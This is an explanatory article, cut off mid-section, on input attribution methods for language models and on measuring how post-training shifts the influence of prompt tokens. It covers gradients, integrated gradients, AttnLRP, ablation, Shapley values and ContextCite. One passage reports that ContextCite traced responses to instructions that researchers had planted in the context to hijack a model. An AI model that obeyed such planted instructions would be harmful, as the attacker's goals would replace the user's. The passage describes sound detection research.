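# Attributing Language Model Outputs to Prompt Tokens Before and After Post-Training

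## What are input attribution and post-training?

Input attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to a language model's output. Post-training turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Researchers have begun to combine the two by scoring the same prompt under the model before and after a training step, then looking for words that gained or lost influence. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) explain that scores from the later model alone can show which words drive its answer, but not whether the same words drove the answer before that step.

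In the same paper, the *reference model* is the model before the training step under study, and the *updated model* is the same model after it. The *attribution shift* is the updated model's score for a word minus the reference model's score. Subtracting the scores fairly takes more care than it seems to.

### From prompt to response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and the network takes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens as its input. Each of the network's several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the text. The state at a position can depend on the states at earlier positions but not on later ones (Laubrock, *Represented but misread*, 2026), and the model predicts the next token from the final layer's state at the last position. So the word "chest"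 in the middle of a prompt can affect the answer only through the positions that come after it, including the last.

A final matrix turns that last state into *logits*, one raw number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(w) for the logit of token w:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / (sum of exp(z(v)) over all tokens v in the vocabulary)

Logits have no absolute scale. Add 10 to all of them and every probability stays where it was. Differences between logits do carry meaning, because the sum at the bottom of the fraction cancels when one probability is divided by another:

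log( p(a) / p(b) ) = z(a) − z(b)

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of token a over token b. It is 0 when the two tokens are equally likely and 2.5 when a is about twelve times as likely as b.

To write a response, the model picks one token, usually by sampling from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this as the chain rule of probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02.

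### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents and rather bad at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both responses begin with the same name, so we can't tell from the text alone whether the words of the prompt influenced both models in the same way.

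Post-training usually happens in stages. In the *Tulu 3* (2024) recipe, each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced and trains it on a different kind of data.

In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, developers train the model to imitate good responses to example prompts, using the same next-token objective as before. This stage also teaches the model the chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. These special tokens are part of the prompt, so attribution methods assign scores to them too.

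**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** starts from the SFT model. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with higher reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

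maximise: average reward − β · KL(model being trained, starting model)

The second term is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift into odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Take a prompt with a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. Let A be the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training, and B the change in the dispreferred answer's. The loss for that pair is

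loss = −log σ( β · (A − B) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Training lowers the loss by raising A relative to B. Only the gap counts, so the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the other one drops further.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Lambert writes that training may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and that many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, which lets the model move far from its starting point. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning has also grown. DeepSeek R1, which made RLVR popular, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Single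 experimental runs in research on how RL scales can now take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, determines which numbers inside the model training may change, and developers can combine it with any of the objectives above. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while the method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices alongside them. For example, a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA update of rank 8 adds the product of two thin matrices (4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096), which is full size, but the two matrices hold only 65,536 numbers between them. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA is also convenient for comparing models, since switching off the added matrices restores the reference model exactly.

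Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. Laubrock describes the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches format and style. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He points to pretrained models that, after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Laubrock's own experiments suggest something in between, at least for the judgments he tested. When models were asked whether German texts came from a human or an AI, their internal states separated the two kinds well but their answers did not, and post-training on average made the answers worse. When models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several pretrained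 models had got wrong. In these experiments, post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already had. Measuring attribution shifts is one attempt to observe such a change through the model's use of the prompt.

### Which model is the "base"?

In this literature, a "base" model often means a pretrained model, but it can also mean whatever model the next round of training starts from, which may already have been post-trained as an assistant.

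Papers on Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, use "base" for models at different stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses "Olmo 3 Base" for the model before any post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the energy used to develop the same family, describes a "shared base" that already includes supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following branch starts from a model already fine-tuned to reason at length, an order that the models' names do not suggest.

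| Reference model | Updated model | Training that the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Think-SFT | SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces |
| Think-SFT | Instruct-SFT | SFT on about 2.2 million examples without the traces |
| Instruct-SFT | Instruct-DPO | DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs |
| Instruct-DPO | Instruct | Reinforcement learning |
| Base | Instruct | All four steps above |
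| Base | RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |

Comparing Base with Instruct-SFT measures the effect of two rounds of instruction tuning, not one, and the two rounds use rather different data. Even Olmo 3 Base was not trained on raw text alone. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in the middle part of its training to prepare it for the stages that followed.

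The same ambiguity appears in attribution work. Ciaperoni and colleagues write in their introduction about what was already present in "the base model", but their experiment starts with instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and fine-tunes them with LoRA on harmful medical advice. Because both the original and fine-tuned models have been through instruction tuning, comparing them isolates the effect of the harmful advice and doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model would mix the two effects.

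"Reference model" has a second meaning. In RLHF and DPO, it is the frozen copy, normally the SFT model, that the training objective measures drift against. The frozen copy is the same as the model before the step when the step under study is an ordinary DPO run, but not when the study compares a pretrained model with the finished assistant.

The choice of comparison often depends on which models are available, since developers do not always publish both the base model and the post-trained one. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, for instance, has no released base model. Olmo 3 comes with checkpoints from every stage.

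### What an attribution score is

Ferrando and colleagues describe input attribution as estimating how much each input element (each token, for language models) contributes to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it more narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Both definitions require an analyst to choose a number to explain, called the *target score*, such as the log-probability of a token or the difference between two logits. A token's attribution score can be negative, which means the token lowered the target score. An analyst can also score longer stretches of the prompt, such as the instruction or the user's question, instead of single tokens.

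The choice of target score changes what an attribution measures. Many tokens with nearly the same meaning compete for probability at each step, and a token's score reflects both grammar and content. Ferrando and colleagues report a remedy from Yin and Neubig (2022), who ask why the model predicts one token instead of a named alternative. A target score that makes this comparison is a *contrastive target*. The simplest example is the log-odds of one answer over another.

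The word "attribution" also covers two neighbouring fields, training-data attribution and component attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes all three kinds as functions that assign scores for a given output, and shows that they share many techniques. They differ in what receives the scores. Suppose a model tells someone with chest pain to wait and see. Input attribution scores the words of that person's message. Training-data attribution scores the examples from which the model learned. In the medical experiment of Ciaperoni and colleagues, the top-ranked example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, with a response that put them down to anxiety or muscle strain. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as a layer or a single neuron. Training-data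 attribution can help find the examples responsible for what training changed, but it does not show which words in a new prompt now count for more.

An attribution does not necessarily describe cause and effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. This is less of a problem for language models, because anyone with access to the model can change a word in the prompt, run it again and compare the outputs. Researchers should test each time whether the scores predict the result.

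### Two words and two models

A small example makes the problem concrete. Ciaperoni and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that stops recommending urgent care after an update, and suggest that the updated model might give more weight to words that play symptoms down, such as "mild", and less to warning signs such as "chest pain". Cut this down to those two expressions. Let c be 1 if the prompt contains "chest pain" and 0 if it doesn't, and let m do the same for "mild". The target score is the log-odds of advising urgent care over advising the user to wait. With numbers chosen for easy arithmetic:

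- the reference model computes 3c − 0.5m
- the updated model computes 2c − 2mc

Only four prompts are possible. The percentages below are the probabilities that the model recommends urgent care when it must pick one of the two pieces of advice, calculated by applying the logistic function to each score.

| The prompt contains | c | m | Reference model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
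| "mild" only | 0 | 1 | −0.5 (38%) | 0 (50%) |
| "chest pain" only | 1 | 0 | 3 (95%) | 2 (88%) |
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 (92%) | 0 (50%) |

In the reference model, "chest pain" adds 3 points and "mild" subtracts half a point, whatever else the prompt contains. In the updated model, "mild" has no effect on its own, but it cancels the entire contribution of "chest pain" when both appear.

For a user who reports mild chest pain, the score falls from 2.5 to 0, and the model goes from strongly favouring urgent care to being equally likely to recommend it or not. The drop isn't obviously due to "mild" alone. "Chest pain" now contributes one point less even in prompts without "mild", and the term −2mc applies only when both expressions appear, so it can't obviously be attributed to either one.

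## How do gradients and relevance propagation assign credit to prompt tokens?

The updated model in the medical example computes 2c − 2mc. Every attribution method has a rule, often implicit, for dividing a term like −2mc between "chest pain" and "mild", and these rules differ.

Most of the methods start from a gradient. Let f be the target score and x_i the embedding of token i. The gradient ∂f/∂x_i is a vector, and each of its entries is the rate at which f changes when the matching entry of x_i increases slightly. Deep-learning software computes the gradients for all tokens in one *backward pass*, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the embeddings. This takes an amount of computation of the same order as running the model.

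### Gradient norm and gradient times input

The simplest score is the size of the gradient, or *gradient norm*:

score(i) = ‖∂f/∂x_i‖

Some researchers add up the absolute values of the entries, and others take the Euclidean length. Either way the score can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the target score. It measures sensitivity, meaning how much f changes when the token's embedding moves a little.

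*Gradient times input* keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

score(i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates this by analogy with linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply a coefficient by the feature's value. The reference model in the example, 3c − 0.5m, is linear, and the method returns exactly its two terms, 3 for "chest pain" and −0.5 for "mild".

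The updated model is not linear. Treat c and m as embeddings with a single entry each. At c = m = 1 the gradients are:

- ∂f/∂c = 2 − 2m = 0
- ∂f/∂m = −2c = −2

Gradient times input therefore gives 0 to "chest pain" and −2 to "mild". "Chest pain" gets 0, even though it is the only expression that can raise this model's score, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the actual prompt. With "mild" fully present, slightly weakening "chest pain" leaves the score at 0. The two attributions also add up to −2, even though f is 0 with both expressions and 0 with neither, because the method counts the interaction twice. The term 2c contributes 2 to "chest pain", and −2mc contributes −2 to each expression.

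Gradients can mislead even when there is only one input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(t) is t for positive t and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 but stops rising at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is the attribution, although x is responsible for the whole rise. This is called saturation. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) warn in *GRAINS* that it also affects language models, because the gradient can shrink when a model is confident, even for a token that is critical to the answer.

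The size of this distortion depends on the target score. If there are two possible answers and f is the probability p of one of them instead of its log-odds, the chain rule multiplies every log-odds gradient by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a model that had only become more confident would seem to rely less on every token of the prompt.

Gradients get noisier as networks get deeper. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "gradient shattering", in which the gradient varies erratically between nearly identical inputs. Test results differ on how much this matters. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), gradient times input placed the subject of a verb among the two highest-scoring tokens 37% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with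 24% for random scores. But in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024), the plain gradient norm often beat more elaborate methods at picking out the one decisive example in a prompt.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* to deal with saturation. Instead of taking one gradient at the prompt, the method averages gradients along a straight line from a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for absent information, to the actual prompt x:

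score(i) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

At α = 0.3, for example, every embedding has moved 30% of the way from its baseline value to its real value.

The baseline for the updated model is the empty prompt, c = m = 0. Along the straight line from the baseline to the full prompt, both variables equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for "chest pain" is 2 − 2α, which falls from 2 to 0 and averages 1. The gradient for "mild" is −2α, which falls from 0 to −2 and averages −1. The attributions are therefore +1 for "chest pain" and −1 for "mild".

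These scores add up to 0, which is the target score on the prompt minus its value on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this holds in general and call the property *completeness*. Another property, *linearity*, explains the individual scores. If f is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Here, 2c contributes 2 to the score for "chest pain", and −2mc contributes −1 to the score for each expression, because the two play identical roles in it. Integrated gradients thus split the interaction's −2 evenly between the expressions, whereas gradient times input assigns the full −2 to each.

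Linearity also helps when comparing models. If two models share the same embeddings for the prompt and the baseline, subtracting one model's integrated gradients from the other's gives the integrated gradients of the difference between their target scores.

An even split is still a convention. If a path adds "chest pain" first and "mild" second, "chest pain" gets +2 and "mild" gets −2. If "mild" comes first, both get 0. All these paths satisfy completeness and linearity, give zero to any input that doesn't affect the function's output, and give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only path-based methods have all four properties. They choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats symmetrical inputs alike. Averaging over every order of adding the words instead gives Shapley values,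 which agree with integrated gradients here but not in general. The paper acknowledges that its method does not address interactions between features. A reader can't tell from a score of +1 for "chest pain" that the phrase contributes 2 points without "mild" and none with it.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. The 2017 paper recommends 20 to 300 steps for most networks and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. By completeness, the scores should add up to a known total, so the approximation can be checked against it. With the paper's summation formula, five steps give 0.8 and −1.2 in the example, for a total of −0.4 instead of 0. Twenty steps give 0.95 and −1.05, for a total of −0.1.

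Nguyen and colleagues used only five steps on language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They needed the scores to find the three most influential tokens in each direction, and a rough ranking may be enough for that. Subtracting one model's scores from another's requires more accurate scores, because the two models can have different approximation errors.

### Choosing a baseline

Attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline for "mild chest pain" is a prompt with only "chest pain", "mild" gets −2 and "chest pain" gets 0. If the baseline contains only "mild", both get 0. Each result is correct for its own comparison, so an attribution has no definite meaning until the analyst states the baseline.

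For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. For text, researchers commonly set every embedding to zero, as Ye and colleagues did. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this worked well. They suggest that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance, but they concede that it isn't a valid input to a text model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, consider the use of zero embeddings as a baseline a basic flaw. An autoregressive model, which predicts each token from those before it, receives the embedding of a real token at every position throughout training. It never trains on a vector of zeros, so its output on one is an extrapolation. By completeness, the attributions must sum to f(x) − f(x′), where f(x′), the output on the baseline, is partly arbitrary.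 Post-training doesn't constrain this output either, so it may change for reasons unrelated to the prompt, which can affect the measured shift in attributions.

Models trained to fill in blanks have a better baseline for integrated gradients, the embedding of their mask token. BERT, for instance, learned from text in which this token had replaced some of the words, so its embedding already represents missing information. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) used this baseline in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*.

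Madsen and colleagues build the same property into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by *masked diffusion*. Its pretraining masks each token with probability t, which varies from 0 to 1, so the model learns from texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. To score a prompt token, they replace it with the mask and record the change in the output's logit. The original and masked prompts are then both the kind of input the model was trained on.

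The approach has limits. Madsen and colleagues are assessing their own model. A mask that is in the training distribution makes the comparison valid, but it doesn't determine how to divide credit between tokens that interact. A learned mask also doesn't fully fix integrated gradients, because the method computes gradients at blends of a mask and a word, which no model sees in training. The approach is hard to apply to existing autoregressive models, because teaching them a mask token would require further training, which would change the models being compared.

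### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) needs no explicit baseline. It gives the output a "relevance" equal to the target score, then works backwards through the network, dividing each value's relevance among the values in the previous layer that produced it. LRP aims for *conservation*, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose a layer computes each output z_j as a weighted sum of its inputs x_i, plus a constant b_j. Writing R for relevance, the rule is

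R_i = sum over j of (x_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive 6 and 2. Implementations add a tiny number to z_j to prevent division by zero.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that this rule doesn't cover. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and adds the output of each to the running state at every position. The attention block contains several heads. In each head, every position produces three vectors, called the query, key and value. The match between one position's query and an earlier position's key determines how much weight the earlier position gets. A softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. The feed-forward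 block works on one position at a time and applies a matrix, a non-linear activation function and another matrix. A normalisation step rescales the state before each block.

Achtibat and colleagues' version, AttnLRP, has a rule for each of these operations. The right-hand column of the table shows how to implement each rule by altering an ordinary backward pass.

| Operation | Where the relevance goes | Change to the backward pass |
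|---|---|---|
| Matrix of weights, or addition | To each input in proportion to its contribution | None |
| Activation function | All of it to the single input | Use output divided by input in place of the slope |
| Normalisation | As for a matrix, treating the standard deviation as a constant | Hold the standard deviation fixed |
| Product of two computed quantities | Half to each factor | Halve the gradient |
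| Softmax | Input i gets x_i · (R_i − s_i · sum of all R), where s_i is output i | None |

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values. An earlier version of LRP for transformers, by Ali and colleagues (2022), treated the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance went back through the values. A token that affected the output only by changing the attention weights would receive no relevance. AttnLRP sends half the relevance through the weights, then through the softmax to the queries and keys.

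One backward pass is enough because relevance at any point in the network equals the value at that point times a modified gradient. For a product z = a · b with gradient g at z, the ordinary gradient at a is b · g. Gradient times input therefore assigns a · b · g = z · g to a, which is all of the relevance of z, and assigns the same amount to b. Halving the gradient at every product removes this double counting, which is the same problem as in the medical example.

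Arras and colleagues do this in standard software by computing the product as half of itself plus half of a frozen copy. The value stays the same, but only the unfrozen half passes a gradient back. On Llama-3.2-1B, their approach ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole method as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. Adding up the entries for a token's embedding gives that token's score.

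AttnLRP needs little compute, which makes long prompts manageable. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a benchmark whose prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, where hundreds of gradient steps per prompt would take a lot of compute.

The method has a drawback that matters for comparing models: its scores depend on how a network computes a function and not just on which function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to LRP in 2017, and the medical example shows it for the newer rules. Imagine two small networks that both compute the updated model's score:

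- Network A calculates 2c and mc separately, then subtracts twice the second from the first. The term 2c gives 2 to "chest pain", and the product gives −1 to each expression.
- Network B first calculates a gate, 2 − 2m, and multiplies it by c. The gate is 0 when "mild" is present, so c gets half of 0 · 1, which is 0. The modified gradient at the gate is half of c, or 0.5. "Mild" therefore gets 0.5 · (−2) = −1, and the constant 2 gets the remaining +1.

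| Method | "chest pain" | "mild" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty prompt | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| AttnLRP rules, network A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| AttnLRP rules, network B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, yet "chest pain" has a score of +1 in one and 0 in the other. If training turned network A into network B, the AttnLRP scores would change even though the model's behaviour had not. That might be useful to someone studying the model's internal workings, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether training changed how the model's answers depend on the prompt.

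The last row also shows that constants can absorb relevance. Softmax absorbs it too, and because softmax gives every position equal weight when all its inputs are 0, Achtibat and colleagues treat it as containing a hidden constant. Token scores from AttnLRP therefore needn't add up to the target score, and the shortfall can differ between two models.

### Why attention weights are not attributions

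Attention heads assign a weight to each earlier position, but these weights are limited as attributions. Achtibat and colleagues point out that they are the same whichever output the analyst wants to explain. For example, a head's weight on "mild" is the same whether the analyst is asking why the model recommended urgent care or why it didn't. Attention weights are also never negative, and they leave out the feed-forward blocks.

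Attention weights can be misleading even about a single head. Ferrando and colleagues note in their survey that the weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Also, beyond the first layer, the state at the position of "mild" already includes information from earlier words.

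*Context-mixing* methods address these last two problems. An early one, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the part of the state that carries over, and multiplies the results across layers. This assumes that attention and carry-over always matter equally. ALTI, introduced by Ferrando and colleagues in 2022, measures their proportions instead. It writes the output of an attention block as a sum of vectors, one for each input position, taking account of the value vectors, the carry-over and the normalisation. It assigns a larger contribution to positions whose vectors are closer to the total, then multiplies the contributions across layers to trace them back to the original tokens.

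ALTI's scores still aren't specific to an output. A successor, ALTI-Logit, fixes this by following each block's contribution to a particular logit. According to Arras and colleagues, it doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back to the prompt.

### Contrastive targets

Gradient and relevance methods all need a target score, and the logit of the chosen token is an awkward choice. If training made the model add the same amount to every logit in response to some word, that word's attribution for a single logit would change even though the model's behaviour stayed the same.

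A contrastive target avoids the problem by using the difference between two logits. Let h be the final state at the last position, and let w(a) and w(b) be the columns of the final matrix for tokens a and b. Then, leaving aside any constants,

z(a) − z(b) = h · (w(a) − w(b))

Anything in h that raises both logits equally cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. Suppose the assistant's reply could begin with "Call" or "Rest". To use made-up numbers, the marker that opens the assistant's turn might add 6 to both logits, because both are plausible first words. "Chest pain" might add 4 to the logit of "Call" and 1 to that of "Rest". An attribution for "Call" alone would rank the marker above "chest pain", by 6 to 4. A contrastive attribution subtracts each contribution to "Rest" from the contribution to "Call", so the marker gets 0 and "chest pain" gets 3.

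For gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, the contrastive score is one token's attribution minus the other's. This doesn't hold for the gradient norm, so Ye and colleagues subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

Finding a suitable alternative can be difficult. To explain benchmark failures, Tan and colleagues compared the first wrong token with a replacement that would have corrected the response. They required a logit difference above 1, partly because changes in numerical precision could shift it by up to about 0.5. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair. Contrastive targets also hide any change that affects both options equally. If fine-tuning made a refusal more likely and both "Call" and "Rest" less likely, the logit difference between "Call" and "Rest" might not change.

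### Special tokens and attention sinks

Special tokens often get large scores even though they contain no information about the user's problem. One reason is that the weights in an attention head must sum to 1, even when no earlier position holds anything useful. Many trained models place the spare weight on the first token, which every later position can reach, and give it a value vector that adds little. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. In many models it's the marker for the beginning of the text. Nothing comes before this marker, so its state is the same for every prompt and can't carry information about the user's message.

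Methods that build on attention weights are especially prone to this. Arras and colleagues compared score maps for Llama-3.2-1B on the five sentences where the model most strongly preferred one verb form to the other. ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the verb's subject but also to the beginning-of-text marker, while AttnLRP concentrated more on the subject. Five sentences only illustrate the difference, and a large score for the marker isn't necessarily an error, since the marker works rather like the constant in a regression and the model might behave quite differently without it.

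Contrastive targets cancel some of this constant part. With integrated gradients, an analyst can also leave the special tokens unchanged in the baseline, so that x_i − x′_i, and therefore the score, is 0 for each of them. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with the start and end markers in their translation model, and Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà did it with BERT's special tokens. This is riskier in a study of instruction tuning, because keeping the chat template's markers fixed gives them a score of 0 in both models, however much their influence has changed.

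## How does removing prompt text measure its influence?

An analyst can find out what a model does without a word by removing the word from the prompt and running the model again. This is called *ablation*, and it needs no backward pass. A gradient, by contrast, describes what happens when the word's embedding changes slightly. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers 26 removal-based explanation methods, which differ in how they remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they turn the measurements into scores.

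### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one piece of the prompt at a time:

score(i) = f(whole prompt) − f(prompt without piece i)

In the updated model of the medical example, f is 0 when the prompt contains both expressions. Removing "mild" raises f to 2, so "mild" gets a score of 0 − 2 = −2. Removing "chest pain" leaves f at 0, so "chest pain" gets a score of 0. Each score is the exact effect of one deletion, but the scores add up to −2 instead of 0, so leave-one-out lacks completeness.

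Gradient times input gave the same two numbers only because the toy score changes linearly with each expression when the other stays fixed, which isn't true of a real network.

Leave-one-out also misses the influence of repeated information. Suppose a user writes "I have chest pain" and later "my chest really hurts", and either sentence is enough for the model to recommend urgent care. Removing just one of them doesn't change the recommendation, so both get a score of 0.

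Leave-one-out needs d + 1 model calls for a prompt with d pieces, one for the whole prompt and one with each piece removed. In tests by Ye and colleagues, it generally picked out the decisive example more often than any gradient method. They call this "somewhat obvious", because no model can solve the puzzles without that example.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To score a prompt, the method adds its pieces one by one, credits each with the change it causes, and averages each piece's credit over every possible order. In the medical example, this gives +1 for "chest pain" and −1 for "mild", the same as integrated gradients, and the scores add up to the correct total of 0.

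The repeated complaint about chest pain gets sensible scores too. Whichever sentence comes first receives all the credit, so on average each receives half.

The drawback is that exact Shapley values require evaluating f on every subset of the d pieces, which takes 2^d calls. That is 4 calls for two expressions and just over a million for 20 sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation called L-SHAP, which varies only the pieces close to the one it is scoring. The number of calls then grows in proportion to d, but the method can't detect an interaction between sentences at opposite ends of a long prompt.

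*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some guarantees of Shapley values can fail when a model samples its outputs, because the same subset of the prompt may produce a different value each time. Scoring one fixed response by its log-probability avoids this problem because it requires no sampling.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to score long prompts with far fewer calls. Their method fits a simple formula, called a *surrogate model*, that predicts how the language model reacts to missing text:

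1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Create random versions of the prompt, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, compute the probability p that the model gives to its original response, and convert it to the logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit the formula logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + ... + w_d·v_d, where v_i is 1 if the version includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't.

The weights w are the attributions. The logit has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula better than a probability does. For a long response, p is tiny, so the logit is very close to the log-probability.

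Step 4 uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

squared error + λ · (|w₁| + ... + |w_d|)

The second term sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences of the context. In one example, 32 versions of the prompt were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine the weights and the constant. According to the theory Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, the number of versions needed is roughly proportional to k · log(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter.

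In the medical example, the log-odds of urgent care is already a logit. Fitting the formula to all four prompts without the LASSO penalty gives +1 for "chest pain", −1 for "mild" and a constant of 0.5. These weights match the Shapley values, but the two can differ when three or more pieces interact, because the methods give different importance to each subset. The surrogate is wrong by 0.5 on all four prompts, since no sum of separate effects can reproduce the term −2mc. Analysts can check for such errors by testing the surrogate on a few random versions of the prompt that were left out of the fit.

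Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two document question-answering datasets and one news summarisation dataset. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals, a test that favours ContextCite because it learns from the same kind of removals. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norm and a measure of semantic similarity. Leave-one-out would need about 167 calls for an average article in one of the datasets.

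In another experiment, the researchers knew which text should score highest because they had planted instructions in the context to hijack the model's response. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, the rate was 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for computer-optimised ones, with only about 20 examples of each. The paper's headline figure of more than 95% therefore holds only for Llama.

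In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack, so the attribution was probably right.

### Predicting ablation effects from attention

ContextCite has to fit a new surrogate for every response. Its successor, AT2, learns a rule that carries over to new prompts. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from attention weights, which are unreliable attributions when simply averaged. Some heads are much more informative than others, so AT2 learns one coefficient θ_h for each head:

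score(i) = sum over heads h of θ_h · (attention from the response to piece i in head h)

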